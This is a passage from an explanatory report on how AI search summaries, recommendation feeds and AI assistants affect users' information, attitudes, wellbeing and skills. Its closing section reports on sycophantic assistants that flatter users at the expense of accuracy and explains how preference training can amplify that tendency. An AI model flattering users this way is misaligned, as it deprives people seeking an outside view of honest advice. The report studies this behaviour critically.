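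The trial also casts doubt on the benefit of AI overviews. With or without them, people rated the quality of information, the ease of finding it and their overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5. More than 95 percent of them noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Overviews may still have saved time or corrected mistakes without people noticing, since the ratings measure neither. AI Mode scored about 3 out of 5, even though many people who disliked it had probably left by then. Some participants installed other extensions to avoid it. But the trial forced AI Mode on these participants for every search, so their ratings are weak evidence about people who choose it for questions that suit it.

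Studies that measured speed are more favourable to AI search. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reviews two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed. When the model was right, people were about as accurate as with ordinary search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023), people researching and comparing products relied too much on the model's answers when these were wrong. Links to sources may not solve this problem. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which links and citations, even incorrect or made-up ones, raised people's trust in AI results.

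Models make fewer mistakes now than in 2023, so users probably get wrong answers less often. But users may not have become better at catching the mistakes that remain. When a tool is nearly always right, people have little reason to check its answers, because they will usually find no mistake.

People may also learn less deeply from a summary. In seven experiments reported by Melumad and Yun in 2025, more than 10,000 participants learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links. Those who used the summaries felt they had learned less, and the advice they then wrote for others was shorter and less original, even when the main facts were the same. This trade-off is hard to avoid because choosing and combining sources is part of how people learn. It matters much less to someone checking when a shop closes than to someone trying to understand a subject. The experiments measured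 learning soon after the search, so they don't show how much either group would remember a year later.

### Opinions and range

AI summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock result pages on publicly debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were smaller, and summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade.

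A fair summary of good evidence should change some minds, but this experiment deliberately used one-sided summaries. It shows that slanted summaries can influence people, but it does not show how often Google's summaries are slanted or whether the effect lasts.

It is also unclear how much an answer adds to the ranking's influence. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another of Epstein's experiments on elections, a biased ranking alone raised support for the favoured candidate by 44.1 percent. Adding a biased answer box above it raised the figure to 48.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the answer box opened fewer results (3.35 on average, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't), so they had fewer opportunities to see a page with an opposing view.

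People can read fewer pages without encountering fewer topics. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. One group got ordinary results, while the other also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With AI answers, the average reader's consumption spread over the equivalent of 5.55 topics instead of 4.58, and the ten most popular topics made up a smaller share of that consumption. Readers also had more in common, as their consumption of the most widely read topics rose by 69 percent.

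These gains depend on counting every AI answer shown on screen as read. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers didn't cover a clearly wider range of topics than before, though they each opened 6 percent more articles because they searched more often. The experiment measured topics, so a reader could see more topics and still get only one point of view on each. All the answers also drew on one newspaper's archive, whereas an engine that searches the whole web can choose from far more sources. Aral and colleagues point to research suggesting that conversational search can lead people towards information that fits their existing beliefs. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI answers narrow the range of what people read, but the *Post* experiment can't rule out narrower views on a contested issue.

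The fall in clicks could eventually leave users with fewer sources for checking an AI answer. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French counterparts as Google introduced AI Overviews in different places at different times. They estimate that the overviews cut search traffic to the English articles by about 5 percent. Publishers that depend on advertising and subscriptions lose income when visits fall, and some may stop producing the material that the summaries are based on. No single user can prevent this by clicking more. Researchers have measured the fall in traffic, but the loss of sources is still a forecast.

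## How recommendation feeds test self-control

People usually go to a search engine with a question and stop once they have an answer. But people often open TikTok or Instagram without looking for anything in particular, and the feed always has another post, so they have to decide when to leave.

### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, a few months before Elon Musk renamed it X. When someone opened the main feed, the system worked roughly like this:

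1. It gathered about 1,500 posts, around half of them from accounts the user followed and the rest from other accounts that seemed likely to interest the user.
2. For each post, a machine-learning model estimated the chance that this user would like it, reply to it, repost it or react in some other way. It based these estimates on past behaviour.
3. The system multiplied each chance by a weight and added up the results to get a score.
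4. It sorted the posts by score, removed those from blocked accounts, limited runs of posts by one author and mixed in advertisements.
5. It recorded how the user reacted, which provided data for later predictions.

The table compares two posts using Twitter's published weights for three kinds of reaction. The percentages are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
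|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| "Show less often", mute or block | −74 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The photo's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 − 74 × 0.0002, or about 0.10. The political post ranks higher, even though the user is more than twice as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to reject the political post. The formula gives angry replies the same weight as friendly ones.

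X has changed its system since then, and other feeds make different predictions. TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch, so its users influence their feeds even when they press nothing. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that can result. The system infers tastes from past behaviour and ranks posts to match, and the user's reactions then reinforce the pattern. People may say they want more variety, but clicks and viewing times don't record that wish.

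### What feeds are worth

Economists measure the benefit of a free product by its consumer surplus, the value users get from it beyond what they pay. Allcott and colleagues report estimates of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year for a single social media platform in the United States. These estimates usually rest on how much money people would accept to leave while everyone else stays, so they can overstate the benefit if people would prefer that nobody used the platform but don't want to miss out alone. They also cover the whole platform, including messages from friends and local groups, so they don't measure how much the feed's ranking adds.

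*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on more than 800,000 Spotify users that isolated the effect of personalisation. One group saw podcast recommendations based on their own music listening, while the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people streamed by 29 percent. It also reduced the diversity of the average person's listening by about 12 percent. Diversity across all listeners rose by 6 percent, meaning that different people's listening had less in common.

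The increase in streams suggests that the recommendations helped people find podcasts they wanted to hear. It is less clear whether the narrowing harmed them. A listener who discovers she loves podcasts about Roman history may be happy to hear little else. The researchers had designed the recommendations only to increase listening, so the experiment doesn't show that every personalised system must narrow people's range this much.

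### What holds attention and what people say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter chose for users with what those users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, about 800 users rated the top posts from their algorithmic feed and from a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. They said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

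Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. About 62 percent of the political posts in the algorithmic feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and the algorithm's selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. This looks like the wrong-measure problem, though only for political posts. The researchers compared posts and didn't change anyone's feed over time, so they didn't measure time spent or lasting effects on attitudes.

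The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that users already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect target too, and some people may give the answer that sounds respectable instead of saying what they want.

Two large experiments changed people's feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without X's cooperation. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. This let them study the effects of both turning the algorithm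 on and turning it off.

| Change | Users | Duration | Effect on use | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: algorithm off | 23,391 | 3 months | About a fifth less time | None detected |
| Instagram: algorithm off | 21,373 | 3 months | About a tenth less time | None detected |
| X: algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current news |
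| X: algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06, possibly by chance | None detected |

The user numbers include the comparison groups. The X study measured use with survey questions, so it gives no figure in minutes.

People given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, which shows that ranking holds people's attention. But the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so the drop doesn't show that people got back time they wanted for something else. The chronological feed also wasn't clearly better for users, since on Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed may have shown less misinformation than usual.

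For several years, the Meta results were the best evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinions. A related experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources supported the same conclusion. But the X experiment suggests that turning an algorithm off is a poor test of its initial effect on users. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more accounts run by conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so some of the algorithm's influence would remain after they switched it off.

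X's algorithm also showed posts from news organisations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did. The shift in attitudes that followed was large enough to move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 percent of it. Party loyalty, hostility towards the other party and wellbeing did not change. The comparison between turning the algorithm on and turning it off is less reliable because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Only 24 percent of participants had originally used the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results are also specific to X in the summer of 2023.

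People follow activists deliberately, so the effect on their autonomy depends, as with the bodybuilding fan, on whether they would keep following these accounts if they knew that the feed favoured conservative content. The experiment didn't test that.

### Leaving for a few weeks

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure its total effect, including the effects of friends, news and habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some with friends and family. They knew less about the news afterwards, but their political views were less polarised. They also used Facebook less after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit had accounted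 for some of their earlier use.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run around the 2020 election with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group did so for one week.

Wellbeing improved in both trials, by 0.09 standard deviations in 2018 and about 0.05 in 2020. Gains of that size move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of 52 to 54 percent of it. But leaving a platform costs little money, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.09 is a quarter to two-fifths of what people gain from programmes such as group training or individual therapy.

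Individual experiences can differ widely from the average. If one user in twenty gained a full standard deviation and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations. It could also be 0.05 if many people felt better while others lost touch with a support group and felt worse. In the 2020 trial, leaving Facebook seemed to benefit mainly people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly women under 25. These results are exploratory, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. We know more about how much overuse varies. In the digital addiction experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. But the people who overuse an app the most don't necessarily suffer the most from it.

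The trials could also have missed larger effects because of their design. The 2018 trial included only people who would leave for less than about $100, so it excluded those who valued Facebook most or found it hardest to give up. Participants left while most of their friends stayed, and leaving might feel quite different if a whole school or town left together. Both trials studied adults for only weeks, so they can't show what years of use do to a twelve-year-old. The trials may also have overstated the benefit of leaving, because participants knew they had left and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

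### Do recommendations lead people to extremes?

Critics of YouTube have long claimed that its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to ever more extreme ones they would not have looked for. Viewing histories alone can't test this claim, because someone who watches a lot of extremist videos will get recommendations for more of them whether the algorithm created the taste or only responded to it.

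In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own choices. The accounts began by watching the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube had the same history for each. One account then kept copying that user's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real user, the opposite of what would be expected if the algorithm were pulling people towards extremes. The difference was greatest for users who watched the most partisan content.

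Records of real browsing fit this result. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, followed 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group, most of whom already felt strong resentment about race or gender, accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline material, so the study doesn't show what the earlier system recommended.

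*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) used about 100,000 automated accounts trained on partisan videos. YouTube's recommendations leaned towards each account's politics, and for accounts on the right they increasingly came from extreme channels. But the accounts had no tastes and couldn't get bored or annoyed, so the audit can't show whether people would have accepted those recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025), nearly 9,000 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube, with either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on their opinions, at least over the short periods tested.

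The strong version of the rabbit-hole claim therefore looks wrong for politics on YouTube in recent years, since most people who watch extremist videos there seem to have wanted them already. A weaker version remains plausible, because a person's choices today may reflect recommendations from years ago, as with the accounts that people on X began following under the algorithm. The YouTube studies also provide little evidence about a teenager on a short-video app who lingers on one dieting video and then gets fifty more. Such repetition could harm the teenager's mood without changing their politics.

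### Addictive design in law

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman argued that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression and anxiety. The features she blamed included infinite scroll and autoplay (MLex, 2026). Meta and YouTube blamed other causes, such as family conflict and trouble at school. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial.

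On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that this was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. Good Morning America reported that jurors split ten to two on every question. They awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70 percent.

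The companies then asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl for a new trial, relying partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. She refused on June 9 (Insurance Journal, 2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that Meta's design features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube said it would appeal too (AP, 2026), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

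The distinction between design and content is legally important but hard to test. Infinite scroll holds people's attention only if the videos interest them, and a feed's ranking is a design feature that works by choosing content. The feed experiments and deactivation trials above studied adults, and none of them isolated the effect of infinite scroll or autoplay. The verdict concerns one woman, so it can't show how many other users suffered in the same way.

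Other juries have had little chance to consider the question. Meta settled a second Los Angeles case before a trial scheduled for November, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with the same two plaintiffs during jury selection.

In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the largest deal so far. The proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, enforced pauses, and no push notifications during school hours on weekdays (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The cap is paternalistic because children don't choose it, but paternalism is easier to justify for children than for adults.

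The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and it can be enforced without an injured person coming forward. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. Companies can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides, and a final decision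 against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

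## What delegating work to AI assistants does to skill

AI assistants usually save people time, whereas overusing a feed takes it away. But people may stop practising the tasks they delegate to an assistant, or never learn to do them.

Shopping lists and the Google effect are examples of cognitive offloading in which the tool mostly stores or finds information and the user still does the reasoning. An AI assistant can also do the reasoning, such as working out why a program crashes or how to structure an argument.

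### Never learned, faded or no longer needed

People use the word "deskilling" for three outcomes. A student who has a chatbot solve all her algebra homework may never learn algebra. An accountant who once built financial models by hand may get worse at it after five years of letting an assistant do it. And some skills stop being worth having, as shorthand did for most office workers.

Researchers can test in an afternoon whether people learn a new skill, but existing skills take months or years to fade, so nearly all the good experiments are about learning. The closest evidence on fading comes from doctors who, after getting used to AI, became worse at spotting abnormalities without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are becoming better or worse at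 working without AI. Nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. AI researchers have paid little attention to the question. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found no papers on deskilling in a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025.

The benefits are easier to measure. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites experiments in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 15 percent more problems and raised software developers' output by about a quarter. In most of these experiments, less experienced workers, who also have the most left to learn, gained the most. InfoQ (2026) reports that observational research by Anthropic suggests AI cuts the time for some tasks by 80 percent when developers already have the relevant skills.

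### Practising maths with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on learning appears in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students, at a large Turkish high school to one of three ways of practising maths. One group had only notes and textbooks. The second also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version of the same model, which was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

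In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then everyone took an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
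| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.2 standard deviations. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, so it removed most of the harm without teaching students more than a textbook would have.

An earlier draft of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* examines why the plain chatbot did harm. The harm probably came from students copying answers instead of working them out. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" A less likely explanation is that the chatbot taught them bad methods, since it gave the correct answer only 51 percent of the time. If it had, students should have done worst on exam questions resembling the problems it got wrong, but its errors had little clear effect on the exam, even though they sharply lowered practice scores.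 If copying was the problem, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve it and might make copying more tempting.

Students were also poor judges of what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better when they hadn't.

Practice scores counted towards students' grades, which may have encouraged copying. The exam also came straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much any group would have remembered a month later.

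### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, ran a similar experiment with adults. They recruited 52 people who regularly wrote code in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

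The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, though with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

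Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
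| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 percent, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant without learning less. But the groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the assistant would be a better test.

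The setting also gave people little reason to learn. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150, and few participants probably expected to need Trio again. Delegating the work was arguably sensible. Even so, some AI users said afterwards that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. InfoQ quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who objects that the study shows how AI affects learning something new but is weak evidence about programmers' general ability. He is right, but programmers have to learn new tools throughout their careers.

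The assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window. Today's coding agents can write, run and correct whole programs with little input. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning further because users don't have to compose detailed questions, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

An assistant built to teach might avoid these losses. Three large randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial of Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a test in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a tutor built into courses at a large American public university.

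| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Use of the tutor | In lessons planned by teachers, for 8 weeks | Optional help during maths practice, over 2 school years | Access through the course |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Course sections without the tutor |
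| Measure | Independent maths test | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers decided how pupils would use the Gemini tutor. They set each lesson's goal and wrote opening questions, pupils worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2 percent of its messages. The trial tested this whole way of teaching, so it can't show how much the AI added to the lesson plans and pair work.

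The Sierra Leone result is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company developed and ran the tests. Stronger pupils gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average and about 0.45 for one who started one standard deviation above.

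Khanmigo also withheld answers, but pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored it. The typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of sessions where they got something wrong. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation, emphasises a higher figure of 0.14 standard deviations. That figure estimates the effect of a full year's active participation in the whole programme, including the ordinary exercises. LA School Report describes similarly low use of another AI tutoring programme, in which pupils averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they should have spent an hour.

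At the American university, the tutor seems to have displaced other work. Participation in the online system that hosts course materials and activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Grades fell too, which suggests that students were not simply learning the same material faster with the tutor. The estimated drop in grades was larger among students whose parents had not gone to university. The evidence on grades is weaker than the headline figure of 0.37 suggests. That figure comes from comparing sections of the same course, while the estimate across all courses was 0.29 and could more easily have arisen by chance. The trial also had only 30 instructors, so differences in their teaching and marking could matter a good deal.

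The closest comparable evidence is more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors built for problems in their own classes, such as a lack of feedback outside scheduled hours. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level and 0.32 at the student level. Most of the classes were in applied science and technology, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

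AI tutors can teach well when students work with them. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among pupils revising for GCSE science exams in Britain. That gain is less reliable because 31 percent of the pupils didn't take the final test, with more dropouts in the comparison group.

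The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that results depend on whether students think through the material with the tutor, and on what they would otherwise have been doing. Lessons in Sierra Leone included time for this thinking, most pupils in Tennessee avoided it, and undergraduates may have used the tutor in place of useful coursework. But the trials also differed in country, age, subject, software and outcome measure, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

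AI tutors don't always need to be restrictive. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with rewards for doing well. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own. These students may have had less reason to copy than the Turkish students, who earned marks for their practice answers. If so, what students are rewarded for may matter as much as how the tutor works.

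### Surveys and brain recordings

Two widely reported studies from 2025 add much less. One, Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, linked heavier AI use to lower self-rated critical thinking. The survey shows only a correlation, and it relies on self-ratings, which are a poor substitute for a test, as the Turkish students' misjudgements show. Heavy users may just be more modest about their abilities.

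The other is "Your Brain on ChatGPT", for which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded electrical activity on the scalps of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Brain areas were less strongly connected in the ChatGPT group. This suggests that people put less effort into a task when a machine does much of it, as they probably do when they use a calculator instead of doing long division. It doesn't show lasting damage. Only 18 people returned for a last session in which they switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, too few to establish that effects carry over.

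Studies of students' grades cover far more people. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 students and an analysis of 500,000 grades at Berkeley. Both found a gap between homework and exam scores in courses exposed to AI. The pattern resembles the Turkish result, but AI could also produce this gap by raising homework scores while students learned as much as before, so the gap is better evidence that homework has become a bad measure of skill than that skill has declined.

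### Calculators and writing

People had similar worries about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful, because they would rely on written marks instead of their own memory. Writing probably did weaken the habit of memorising long texts, but few people would give it up to get that habit back. In a 1986 review of 79 studies of school calculators, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart concluded that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils.

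This history is a good reason to doubt that every lost skill is a harm. Timing also appears to matter. A tool that spares an expert tedious work can keep a beginner from learning the skill, and calculators seemed to do harm at an age when pupils are still mastering arithmetic.

AI assistants still make mistakes that are hard to predict, and people need some skill to catch them, whereas a calculator is almost never wrong and seldom needs checking. Assistants also cover far more of what people do. Someone who uses a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, but someone who asks a chatbot how to save for retirement may hand over the choice of method and part of the choice of goal.

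The difference in reliability is shrinking. The chatbot in the Turkish experiment got about half the practice problems wrong, and current models would get nearly all of them right. As models improve, people have less need to check routine work, and more skills may fall out of use, as shorthand did. But people who oversee AI in high-stakes work still need to recognise failures, and they get little practice when failures are rare. Aviation has faced this problem for years, and Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to rely less on autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

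### When lost practice costs autonomy

A driver who can't cross town without satellite navigation has lost little autonomy, because they still choose where to go. A junior programmer who can't tell whether an assistant's code is safe loses more, because they have to trust the code and so have less control over work they are responsible for. They also depend on the company that supplies the assistant, which can raise the price or withdraw the model.

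Losing practice at setting one's own goals would reduce autonomy even more. A person can work out what they think about having children by writing an essay on the question or talking it over with friends. Someone who has an assistant produce the reasons misses some of that process, even if the reasons are good. None of the learning experiments measured this kind of loss. They tested maths, programming and other school or university subjects, so applying their results to moral or personal judgement is speculative.

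Whether people have chosen the trade-off depends partly on whether they can see it. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot couldn't, so their willingness to use it is poor evidence that they accepted learning less. Shen and Tamkin's participants judged their learning more accurately, since those without AI said they had learned more, and they had. A short test without the assistant would show people what they can still do alone and leave the choice to them.

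The experiments suggest that people who want to learn can often avoid the trade-off. A tutor can give explanations, hints and corrections while leaving the solving to the student, but students who hand over the solving lose the practice. Losing it is no problem for someone who wants only the finished code, but people use the same chat window for both purposes, and the same person may want an answer or a lesson at different times.

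An optional teaching mode helps only users who turn it on and make the effort. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way. In a classroom, teachers can supply some of the missing structure. Adults learning at work seldom have a teacher, and an employer who rewards only speed gives them a reason to take the answer instead of working it out.

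## How assistants that agree with users affect judgement

People also ask assistants for advice on questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether they were unfair to a flatmate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. People who ask for this kind of advice often want an outside view. A sycophantic assistant, which agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, doesn't give them one.

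### How training can reward agreement

Developers have typically trained assistants in four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing.
2. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
3. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

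Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also use other material, such as examples based on written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

A slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. In the usual formula, the difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.405. A common form of step 4 multiplies the assistant's odds of giving the flattering answer by e^(0.405/β), where β controls how closely the assistant is kept to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so an assistant that used to flatter half the time would do so 98 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training mixes many kinds of request.

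People have several reasons to rate flattery highly. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people like to see themselves as generous and honourable, and that they judge algorithms as fairer when the result favours them. A user can also feel the comfort of hearing "you did nothing wrong" immediately, but may not find out for weeks that a friend is still angry. In the review *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call reliance on such immediate reactions "alignment myopia". Relying on ratings creates the same wrong-measure problem as relying on watch time.

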